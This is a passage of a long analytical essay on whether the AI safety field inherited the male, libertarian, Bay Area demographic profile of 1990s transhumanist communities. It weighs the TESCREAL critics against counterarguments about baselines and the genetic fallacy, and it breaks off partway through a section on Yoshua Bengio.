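# Who Founded AI Safety: The Demographic Profile of 1990s Transhumanism and How Far It Lasted

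## The 1990s transhumanists, the AI safety field and how their members are counted

AI safety is the effort to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence, and the field consists of people who are paid or funded to do this work. Some are alignment researchers, who do technical work on making AI systems act as intended. Others work on governance, which covers law, policy and the conduct of the companies that build AI. Organised concern about dangerous AI began before the profession existed, in small online circles of transhumanists in the 1990s. Transhumanists hold that humans should use technology to exceed the present limits of body, mind and lifespan.

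Writers looking back on the 1990s transhumanists usually describe them as male, English-speaking, clustered around the San Francisco Bay Area, working in software or another part of computing, and libertarian-leaning. Critics add that they were white, a claim that needs its own evidence. The dispute is about whether the AI safety field inherited this five-trait profile, whether it narrowed the field's perspective, and whether growth has since changed the profile.

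### The communities and the people who link them

The Extropians came first. Max More and Tom Bell were graduate students when they set up the Extropy Institute to promote "extropy", Bell's word for the opposite of entropy. *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006) dates the founding to 1990, while *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) gives 1992. The institute published a magazine and ran conferences, but its email list reached further, and Bostrom recalled that many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, the list's manager, McFadzean (1996), reposted the welcome message sent to new subscribers. It listed life extension, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence among subscribers' shared interests and noted that many of them called themselves libertarians. It also warned that arguments for socialised medicine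 were likely to be refuted and then met with silence. The institute closed in 2006.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 as a broader body for transhumanists of any politics. Bostrom announced it to the Extropians list (*Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, 1998), offering free membership and setting out to make transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline". He promised to publicise the risks of new technologies along with the benefits.

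Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than humans. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By its own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years of the founding that giving such a system human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that. MIRI is now based in Berkeley and argues for a halt to AI development.

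LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, opened in 2009. Its first posts were Yudkowsky's essays, most of them from Overcoming Bias, a blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson had been the main writers since 2006.

Effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, became a main source of money and recruits for AI safety. According to the EA Forum's *machine intelligence research institute* entry, by July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to the movement, and more than $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

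Today's AI safety field is more mixed than any of these communities. Its members work in AI companies, universities, charities and government bodies, and many never posted on a transhumanist mailing list.

Three men connect the Extropians' list to AI safety. Hanson was a regular on the list in the mid-1990s and later wrote alongside Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. Bostrom went from the list to the WTA, and in 2005 to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he directed until it closed in 2024. The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. A year before he had an institute of his own, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how the Extropy Institute and similar bodies had found their funders and volunteers and what their charters contained. His email signature at the time included the words "Voting for Libertarians".

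In a reader's comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, Max More named Bostrom and Yudkowsky as Extropian participants and credited Extropians with creating Bitcoin and developing neural networks. He has an interest in making the Extropians look influential, but the mailing list's archive supports him on Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

### What "inherited" can mean

The profile lasted in the simplest sense if the same people stayed on. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson did, and anyone can check further cases by matching names in old archives against names in the field today. But the number of people who stayed limits how much this can explain. Take an invented field of 500 people in which 20 are veterans of the 1990s, 18 of them men. If the other 480 were half men and half women, the field would have 258 men, or just under 52%. Twenty veterans can influence what everyone else reads and whom they trust,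 but their presence alone cannot keep a field mostly male.

The word can also mean that later people came in through channels the first group built. For example, LessWrong's *history of less wrong* says that some of the forum's first users came from SL4, a transhumanist mailing list Yudkowsky had started around 2001, and that he turned to teaching rationality partly to find and train AI safety researchers. People tell their friends about a forum, and those who hire tend to know the people who write on it. A small first group can therefore affect the makeup of a much larger one long after newcomers outnumber it, which is known as a founder effect. Evidence for a founder effect has to show how people arrived, and that those who came through the old channels fit the profile more closely than those who came in other ways.

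The later group may also resemble the earlier one without having inherited its makeup. Computing is a mostly male occupation, so two groups that recruit from it will both be mostly male even if neither has heard of the other. A field should therefore be compared with its baseline, the makeup of the population it recruits from. If the baseline is 75% men, a field that is also 75% men has no surplus for its founders to explain. A field that is 90% men has a surplus of fifteen percentage points, and a founder effect is one of several possible explanations for it.

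The five traits need not have carried over together. Location might have carried over through channels, since an institute in Berkeley draws people to Berkeley, while the sex ratio came from the baseline and the libertarian politics did not carry over.

### Who gets counted

Nearly all the figures on these communities come from self-selected samples. Someone posts a questionnaire on the community's own list or forum, some of the members who see it fill it in, and the organiser publishes percentages. The transhumanists knew about this problem. When a member of one of their mailing lists asked in 1998 how many transhumanists there were worldwide, Kathryn Aegis answered that any figure would rest on "self-identification in a self-selected grouping". Prengel (1998), in *Re: Re: Number of transhumanists*, quoted her and asked for a firmer measure, such as the number of paid members or list subscribers.

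Volunteer surveys over-represent the keenest members because they answer most often. An invented forum with 1,000 users illustrates the effect. Of the 100 who read it every day, 90 are men, and of the 900 who visit occasionally, 630 are men, so men are 72% of all users. Sixty daily readers and 90 occasional ones answer a survey, with the same mix of men and women as in their groups. Men return 117 of the 150 forms, or 78%. The daily readers are a tenth of the users but supply 40% of the answers. Collecting 50% more forms from each group would still give 78%, so a large number of responses does not prevent the bias.

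In the example, the error makes the forum look more male than it is, because the daily readers were more male than the rest. If the most active members of a real community fit the profile less well than its casual members, the error makes the community seem to fit the profile less well than it does. Nobody can tell which kind of error a survey has without information on the people who did not answer.

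A random sample would solve the problem, but it requires a full list of members, and none exists for any of these populations. Anyone could subscribe to the Extropians' mailing list, LessWrong users can write under pseudonyms, effective altruism has no membership roll, and there is no register of AI safety workers. Training programmes are a partial exception because they have records of everyone they admitted, but those records cover only their own intake.

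The size of the Extropian population depends on who is counted. *Re: Extropian cult listing* (Troyan, 1997) quotes a reference site's entry that put the Extropians at "fewer than 500 members". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports about 2,000 authors in some eight years of messages, a count that leaves out subscribers who only read. The figures don't conflict, because the first refers to members and the second to everyone who posted.

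Fees also affected who was counted. According to the rates in McFadzean's message, joining the Extropy Institute cost $40 for an American and $62 by airmail for someone overseas, so a count of paying members was probably skewed toward Americans from the start. Joining the WTA was free, so being on its membership list is weaker evidence of commitment.

The Extropians argued about how to count their members in February 2001, after one member posted figures on the group's makeup. He conceded that the figures covered only people willing or able to pay. Others preferred to go by conference audiences. Rasch (2001), in *Re: anybody out there?*, objected that many of the women at conferences had probably come with a partner and would not call themselves Extropian. Amara Graps, who had been to several conferences, remembered it differently. Another message under the same heading proposed giving everyone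 at the door of the next conference a one-page anonymous form, with a drop box for returns. This would have been a better method than most later ones, because giving everyone a form leaves less room for self-selection than posting a link on a forum.

The list's automatic records do not fill the gap, because the software could not record whether the person behind an address was a man, a programmer or a libertarian. It produced weekly statistics, and Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded one set from a quiet stretch, showing 24 messages, 21 posters and a ranking of email addresses by kilobytes sent.

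Organisers write their questionnaires in English and post them on English-language sites, which partly explains why respondents speak English. Surveys from different years are also hard to compare. LessWrong's activity peaked in 2011–13 and bottomed out in 2016–17, after many core members had left for their own blogs or for offline projects, and *A Brief History of LessWrong* records that a new team led by Oliver Habryka took over in 2017. A difference between surveys from before and after the slump may mean that members changed, or only that different people were around to answer.

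### Ratios and shares

Some sources give the balance of the sexes as a ratio and others as a percentage. Men's share is the number of men per woman divided by that number plus one. Nine men to one woman is 9 ÷ 10, or 90% men, and 2.6 men to one woman is 2.6 ÷ 3.6, or 72%.

The same change can look very different as a ratio and as a share. Halving a 9:1 ratio of men to women, to 4.5:1, lowers men's share only from 90% to 82%, while halving a 2.6:1 ratio lowers it from 72% to 57%. A fall from 9:1 to 2.6:1 nearly triples women's share, from 10% to 28%, but leaves it well short of half.

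Ratios of men to women also leave out anyone who is neither and anyone who skipped the question. A survey with 85 men, 10 women and five others has a ratio of 8.5 to one, which converts to 89% men, although men returned only 85% of the forms. When two sources differ by a few points, this is one of the first things to check.

### The four questions in dispute

The usual description of the early transhumanists is a composite. The Observer (1995) found computer programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, most of them American, in an apartment in Culver City, near Los Angeles. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, traced the movement to "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture", although Vita-More (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, had already told him that this was incorrect and that the movement's origins were international and politically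 varied. The movement's link to the Bay Area is also doubtful. The first Extropian conference met there, in Sunnyvale, but the Extropy Institute's address in 1996 was in Marina del Rey, also near Los Angeles.

Testing whether the profile persisted requires tracing each trait separately through LessWrong, effective altruism and the AI safety field. The available samples are self-selected, and different organisers collected them years apart.

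If some of the demographic profile did persist, the cause could be a founder effect or a shared baseline. Both can produce the same percentage, so the percentage alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who group transhumanism and related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, say that the founders' demographic profile did harm. Others reply that the soundness of an argument about AI risk does not depend on who makes it. Membership figures alone cannot settle this disagreement, because they do not show whether different founders would have worried about different things.

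## The case that AI safety inherited a narrow membership and its blind spots

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years inside the movements they now criticise, working largely on AI safety. Their acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* dates to 2023, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect smarter-than-human AI to remake the world and want to bring that about. Cosmists hope intelligence will spread through the universe. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Longtermists hold that people should give heavy weight to effects on the far future when deciding what to do now.

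### The line of descent

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres begin their history well before the 1990s, with eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. The history continues with the Extropians and later movements, which Gebru and Torres say share many of the same people and hopes. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces the paper, they argue that Anglo-American eugenics is the source of much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or exceed people across most intellectual work.

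"The TESCREAL Bundle", by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, argues that a vision of the future in which superior minds replace or transform present humans passed from eugenicists through transhumanists to people trying to build AGI. It also argues that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability came with that vision and remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. Its evidence includes an email about race and intelligence that Nick Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996.

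Torres gave a shorter version in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, which interviews several of the First Monday authors. Torres said that profit explains why Google and Microsoft put billions into AI companies, but not why anyone founded companies to build AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had a long history in the movement before they co-founded DeepMind, and Torres said they founded it because they had learned there that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Torres made the same claim about OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that AI safety too "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement". Torres's Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, gives "common origins" to AI's boosters, who are racing to build AGI, and its doomers, who warn that it could kill everyone.

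Transhumanism has had left-wing members, but Torres told Hendrix that they contributed little to the wider movement and that its more libertarian strain influenced the race to build AGI.

The academic study of human extinction traces back to some of the same people. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide existential risk studies, the study of threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, into three waves. They describe the worldview behind the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, looked at how much influence that worldview still had. They found that two of Bostrom's papers defining existential risk had 1,046 citations between them in May 2021, while one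 of the few papers to propose an alternative had 24.

### What the critics say about the members

Criticism of transhumanism's narrow membership predates the acronym TESCREAL. Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who taught in the Bay Area, criticised the movement for years on his blog, Amor Mundi. He described it as a white, male and privileged subculture whose members mistook their own wishes for humanity's future. He argued that talk of superintelligence, vastly longer lives and unlimited abundance replaced political argument about who pays for real technologies and who benefits from them.

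Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made a similar point in a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that the loudest people warning about superintelligence were affluent white men, and that to them a machine that might dominate humans could well look like the biggest threat. Her claim was about the group's priorities as well as its makeup, since people notice the dangers that could reach them. She argued that ordinary software was already harming other people, citing among other examples ProPublica's finding that a program US courts used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants about twice as often as white ones.

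Cremer and Kemp cited a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. They gave no figures for existential risk studies itself, but called the field "variably homogenous" in income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality, religion and professional background. They acknowledged that many academic disciplines have the same problem. They also wrote that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that analytic moral philosophers dominate its top ranks even though the subject needs many disciplines.

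They also objected to the field's sources of funding. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021, and Elon Musk, another donor to the field, sat on the advisory board of Kemp's own centre. They argued that existential risk researchers were an elite, because governments and the United Nations had begun to listen to them. They used the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce.

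Cremer and Kemp compared the field's outlook to the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 name for Silicon Valley's mix of technological determinism and free-market economics. The comparison is about ideas, which a researcher in Oxford could hold without having worked in software or lived in California.

### How newcomers come in

The founders were too few to fill today's field, so the case must explain how later arrivals came to resemble them. Shazeda Ahmed gave the fullest explanation in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), written with four colleagues she met at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy: Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. They call the field an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and ask what keeps it going.

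Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that the group began with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund spent heavily on effective altruist and longtermist causes in 2022 and closed when the exchange went bankrupt. The group then analysed four of the community's activities: its web forums and career advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its research papers and its prize competitions. In a separate study they asked people working on alignment what the work consisted of and how they knew they were making progress.

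Ahmed and her colleagues use an invented student, who they say resembles many real ones, to illustrate how people usually enter AI safety. She studies computer science at an American university and worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI smarter than humans, and follows the group's links to online forums about doing the most good. She decides to work on the risks of AI and takes a job at a technology company that builds large language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the forums. By then the same community has influenced her choice of career, her reading and her view of the subject.

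Ahmed told Overthink that the field's recruits had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, along with some philosophy. They read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's works on effective altruism. Many worked at technology companies. Researchers posted their work on forums without peer review, and others built on it quickly because they thought time was short. The community also had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, so its members could fund a study, publish it and take it to policymakers without leaving their network.

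On the critics' account, membership can stay narrow without anyone keeping people out. A nursing or law student is less likely to hear about the reading group, and someone who joins but finds the books unconvincing is less likely to apply for the grants. If each step loses slightly more of the people who differ from those already inside, the group left at the last step will be narrow.

Money can also bring people in before they accept the ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching without looking into the purpose behind the money. Others told her they disagreed with some effective altruist ideas but liked the community. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the First Monday issue, described a "funnel" that pulls scientists and policy people into one ideology. He put effective altruist and longtermist spending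 on congressional fellowships at $10 million a year and asked what other views that money crowds out. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder complaint, that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's faults by building their own intellectual world but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

### Why a narrow group might choose badly

Cremer and Kemp object to relying on one unusual view in a subject where the evidence is thin and the consequences fall on everybody. They call this view the techno-utopian approach and say it consists of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being summed over everyone who ever lives). They do not argue that the approach is false because few people hold it, and write that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical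 pillars are wrong or right".

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe reflects particular values. It includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest attainable level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under that definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable, fairly equal human life without much new technology are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would rank the two together. They also point to a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism.

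The same choice can be hard to see in a calculation. Bostrom supposed a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day live, or 10⁵² expected people. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10⁴⁰ would then be worth 10¹² expected lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive now. This result depends almost entirely on counting possible future people as much as living ones. Cremer and Kemp think a varied group would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of such a future, while the techno-utopian approach could recommend it.

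They argue that the ranking of dangers is also partly "an expression of researchers' personal preferences, biases, and imagination", because so little evidence constrains it. Nobody can yet rule out the various stories of how AI might kill everyone, so a field looking for a single cause of extinction can rank AI above climate change, for which there is far more data.

Cremer and Kemp's most pointed example compares AI with biology. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranked AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet he recommended research on aligned AGI over delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers on biological risk were often much readier to stop dangerous work. One explanation is that bans are more practical in biology, but they had seen no convincing argument for that. Another is that the techno-utopian future requires advanced AI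 but not gain-of-function experiments, which make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. If so, the researchers' hopes for the future determined which remedies they took seriously.

The remedies can themselves be dangerous. Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considered having everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities could stop anyone about to use a civilisation-destroying technology. Cremer and Kemp feared that an autocrat could use such arguments, and wanted public surveys and citizens' assemblies as a check. They also expected wider participation to improve accuracy, citing Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorems about diverse groups of problem-solvers.

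Other critics find different blind spots. In Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argues that the field keeps renewing its sense of urgency, and that much of this urgency comes from American fear that China will build AGI first. Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires' plans for superintelligence, space colonies and escape from death rest on bad science and give them a reason to treat present problems as minor.

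Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* is about political judgement. It was written after a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and safety insiders condemned. It suggests that the violence may have been foreseeable, because a technical community focused on existential risk had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.

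### Where the critics disagree

Cremer and Kemp wrote as existential risk researchers and wanted the field to continue. They concluded that the case for studying existential risk "has been made" and asked for more varied people, better methods and public oversight. Even so, Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to release the paper and whether effective altruist funders would punish them and their institutions for it. When they reprinted the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) still described the techno-utopian approach as dominant, and added that it suits elites who contribute to the risks.

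Gebru and Torres reject the goal of AGI. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, which others can test, and argue that nobody can test the safety of a system meant to do everything. Jenna Burrell, Metcalf's co-editor, told Hendrix that the critics did not want to offer a rival grand vision. Cremer and Kemp do not make eugenics part of their case.

They also date the origins differently. Gebru and Torres go back to the eugenicists, while Ahmed and her colleagues start in the early 2000s. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* brings in the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, some thirty years before the Extropians organised, that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

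The critics also describe different groups. Carrico wrote about transhumanists, Crawford about prominent people warning of superintelligence, and Cremer and Kemp about a research field that also covers pandemics and nuclear war. Ahmed and her colleagues come closest to describing today's AI safety field, but Ahmed reports its recruits' degrees, reading and employers, not their sex or race.

### The premises

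Put together, the critics' case has five premises that evidence could support or undermine:

1. The people who first organised concern about dangerous AI in the 1990s mostly fitted the profile, and most of them were white.
2. The AI safety field grew out of their communities, through people, ideas, institutions and money.
3. The field's ways of recruiting kept it narrow, so that its members resemble the founders more than its baseline would predict.
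4. This narrowness affected which risks the field put first, which methods it trusted and which remedies it considered.
5. A more varied group would have made better choices.

No single critic defends all five in this form. Gebru and Torres put most weight on descent, which James Hughes and Eli Sennesh dispute. Ahmed and her colleagues say the most about recruitment, and Cremer and Kemp say the most about judgement.

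Some of the premises could be false without undermining the others. Cremer and Kemp's argument would be unaffected if the Extropians turned out to be a diverse group, because it concerns the people doing the research now. Gebru and Torres's argument would be seriously weakened if AI safety had arisen separately, since today's attitudes would then need another explanation.

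## The case that the lineage explains little and the arguments stand on their own

People reject the critics' case for at least four reasons, and many who accept one of them reject the others. Some say the field would be mostly male and technical no matter who had founded it. Others say the founders' identity has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Left-wing transhumanists say the critics have the movement's past wrong. And some people accept the critics' whole history but think it describes a field that no longer exists.

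### Other causes

On this view, AI safety recruits from computing and mathematics, often at elite universities, and would have drawn the same kinds of people even if the Extropians had never existed. A field that needs people who can train neural networks has to recruit where they study and work, and most of the people there are men. It will work in English because computer scientists publish in English, and much of it will settle around the Bay Area because the AI companies did. Libertarian politics is the one trait this account does not obviously explain.

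Axios' *Another century of gender inequality in computer science* reported a projection that computer science would not reach gender parity until around 2137. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios, "There's solid evidence that people start dropping out of the pipeline in high school". He was talking about computer science in general, so applying his remark to AI safety is an extrapolation. But if girls who might have become alignment researchers gave up computing in high school, AI safety forums and reading groups did not cause their absence from the field.

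The study behind the projection also found that men were increasingly likely to write papers with other men, even as the number of women grew. A field can stay mostly male through such habits without any shared ideology.

Fortune (2024) similarly attributed the standing of Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to their careers in academia and big technology companies, which it described as long hostile to women. Torres instead explains Hassabis by his history in the transhumanist movement. Both explanations could be true, but only Torres's depends on the Extropians.

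This view denies premise 3. To refute it, the critics would need to find a surplus over the baseline, concentrated among people who came through LessWrong or effective altruism. A comparison with AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased software, would also help. If that field recruited from the same departments and had a much more even sex ratio, the departments could not be the whole explanation.

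Whether a field looks unusually male can depend on the baseline. Suppose 60% of a hypothetical field's jobs are technical and 40% are in governance, and that men hold 80% of computing jobs and half of policy jobs overall. The field's baseline is then 68% men. If the field is 75% men, it is seven points above that baseline but five points below computing alone. A critic would add that filling governance jobs with computer scientists is one of the recruiting habits in dispute.

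Even if the view is right, it does not rebut Cremer and Kemp's criticism, since a field that is narrow because computing is narrow can still have blind spots.

### Irrelevance

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by where it came from when the case for it rests on something else. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany restricted smoking, and when Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry brought up the precedent. The evidence that smoking causes harm does not depend on who acted on it first.

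Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explained why a belief's origins so rarely show that it is false. Whether the cat is on the mat depends only on the cat and the mat, not on who believes it or why. Origins can still count in a belief's favour. If someone believes the cat is on the mat because they saw it there in good light from a few feet away, the belief is probably true, because vision is reliable under those conditions.

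The reverse inference, from an unreliable source to a false belief, is much weaker. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable but right half the time. Someone who learns that a belief came from one has lost a reason to hold it but gained no reason to think it false. To conclude that it is false, they would have to show that its source is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement applied the same test to arguments based on the class, gender or race of the people who hold a belief.

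So even if every founder of AI safety had been a libertarian programmer from California, critics would have to show that such men are usually wrong about AI before they could infer that it is safe. Few critics make this argument. Cremer and Kemp disclaim the inference, and Gebru and Torres use their history largely to explain why companies want to build AGI, which is a causal claim and not a fallacy.

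The best-known statement of the irrelevance view from inside the lineage is Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). He warned against expecting to learn about a technical question by psychoanalysing the people involved: "If technical arguments exist, they get priority." His example was the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. So much experimental evidence now supports the structure that the dream no longer matters.

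Yudkowsky has an obvious stake in this rule, but he also limited it. He wrote that when the evidence is less clear-cut, people need to consider where an idea came from, and that anyone who loses confidence in a source should doubt everything they learned from it. Hal Finney suggested calling this legitimate use of an idea's origins the "genetic heuristic". Finney was one of the Extropians' writers, according to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*.

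AI extinction risk is closer to the uncertain case than to benzene. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and a prominent voice for taking the risk seriously, acknowledged in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that there is no past experience with machines more capable than people from which to draw statistics. So by Yudkowsky's rule, the origins of the worry deserve some weight, though less than the arguments.

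Bengio gives origins about that much weight when answering his opponents. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he observes that calls to speed up AI often come from very rich people and lobbies with money at stake. He also answers those calls directly, arguing that a rapid doubling of life expectancy would not be worth a risk of everyone dying.

Other papers examine the arguments without considering the backgrounds of the people who make them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates three common objections from the popular media as arguments. It notes that scholars have published hardly any systematic defence of the sceptical position. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the positions of prominent figures into numbered premises. One of the investor Marc Andreessen's premises can be assessed without knowing anyone's age, sex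 or politics. It holds that existential-risk arguments contradict themselves by imagining a machine powerful enough to destroy the world yet limited enough for a bug to derail it.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, applied the same approach to the calculations about future people that critics find most alarming. People who worry about AI generally expect it soon and think the danger is substantial. Someone who cared only about the living would also worry if they expected AI to kill everyone within 30 years. Brennan concluded that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This also contradicts premise 4, because it attributes the ranking of AI above climate change to forecasts, not a worldview.

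The genetic fallacy is judging a claim that somebody has made and defended by its origin, and questioning the choice of which claims to examine does not commit it. A reader's comment under *The Genetic Fallacy* illustrates this with an invented drug company. Its scientists expect one side effect to make their drug fail, so they spend nearly all their effort on it and honestly and correctly conclude that the drug does not cause it. The drug then does harm in a way that nobody studied.

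A research field can go wrong in the same way. Anyone can assess the claim that AI could cause human extinction on its merits, but the claim that AI is the largest existential risk also depends on how carefully people have studied the other risks. If the people ranking the risks came mostly from computing, an error in the ranking could survive even if every paper on AI was correct. Origins also matter for questions of value. No experiment can settle whether a billion years of modest human life would be a catastrophe, so it matters more whose preferences shaped the definition of catastrophe.

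LessWrong readers have disagreed about how far to take this. In a forum discussion titled *Do We Underuse the Genetic Heuristic?*, one participant was surprised that Yudkowsky had been so critical of judging ideas by their origins.

Someone who holds the irrelevance view can accept the critics' history and still deny that it supports premise 5, because showing that a different group would have chosen better requires showing what was wrong with the choices. No survey could refute that logical point. But critics could still defeat its use here by finding a serious danger that outsiders raised and the field ignored, or by showing that people from other backgrounds forecast AI's effects more accurately from the same evidence.

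### A wrong history

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to Gebru and Torres in 2023 with the article "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes, a former secretary general of the WTA, directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. They say that the critics treat a politically mixed movement as a single ideology and, as their title indicates, that the attack resembles a conspiracy theory. They criticized the acronym again on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

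Torres has not softened the claim that critics object to. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres described transhumanism as "basically eugenics on steroids".

Hughes also has evidence that the movement was politically mixed. He told Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism* that the "libertarians were only about 20 percent globally" in the WTA's membership surveys, and that about twice as many members were on the left. He is a socialist and has belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since its founding convention in 1982. In *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, his institute, IEET, looks back on twenty years of arguing for a universal basic income and working on how to regulate human genetic engineering.

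His surveys covered the broader WTA, so they cannot show that the Extropians themselves were mixed. The Extropians' own statements suggest they were not. Philosophy for Life quotes them calling taxation extortion and urging one another to avoid it, and describes a plan for an offshore utopia with its own cryptocurrency.

Hughes conceded to Technoprogressive Hub that most transhumanists have been heterosexual men and that few took much interest in transgender rights, although the movement claims to value people's freedom to change their bodies. He also said that the movement's politics had changed since his surveys, partly because of billionaires' money. He recalled that WTA members began to talk about seasteading, the building of self-governing settlements at sea, when the investor Peter Thiel's money started to reach the organization.

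Which ideas came from transhumanism is also disputed. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, R.U. Sirius told Torres that as editor of the transhumanist magazine h+ from 2007 to 2010 he mostly heard about life extension and other enhancements. He seldom came across the idea of sacrificing living people for the sake of future ones. Torres agreed. But Sirius's recollection does not clear the movement's leaders, since Bostrom made the calculation about future lives that Cremer and Kemp attack.

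Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who believes one of the seven ideas as believing them all. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the bundle, although Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research and Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. If descent from transhumanism fits both positions, it cannot explain why anyone holds either one. Brennan grants, though, that the label identifies assumptions the two men share, such as that human minds are not special and that the future will soon become very strange. Readers can miss these assumptions when everyone in a debate holds them, and to that extent Brennan supports the critics.

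The wrong-history view denies the political part of premise 1 and disputes the version of premise 2 that goes back to eugenics. An archive study could test this view by identifying who moved from the transhumanist lists into AI safety and recording their politics at the time. If nearly all of them came from the libertarian wing, the critics could still be right about the people who went into AI safety, even if Hughes is right about the movement as a whole.

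### A changed field

Bengio's history is the best evidence that concern about AI no longer depends on the lineage. His research career began in 1986, and for most of it he did not think about how others might misuse his results, because they seemed so far from human abilities. He began to consider AI's social effects about a decade ago and helped produce the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of AI, and understood its argument but continued his work as before.

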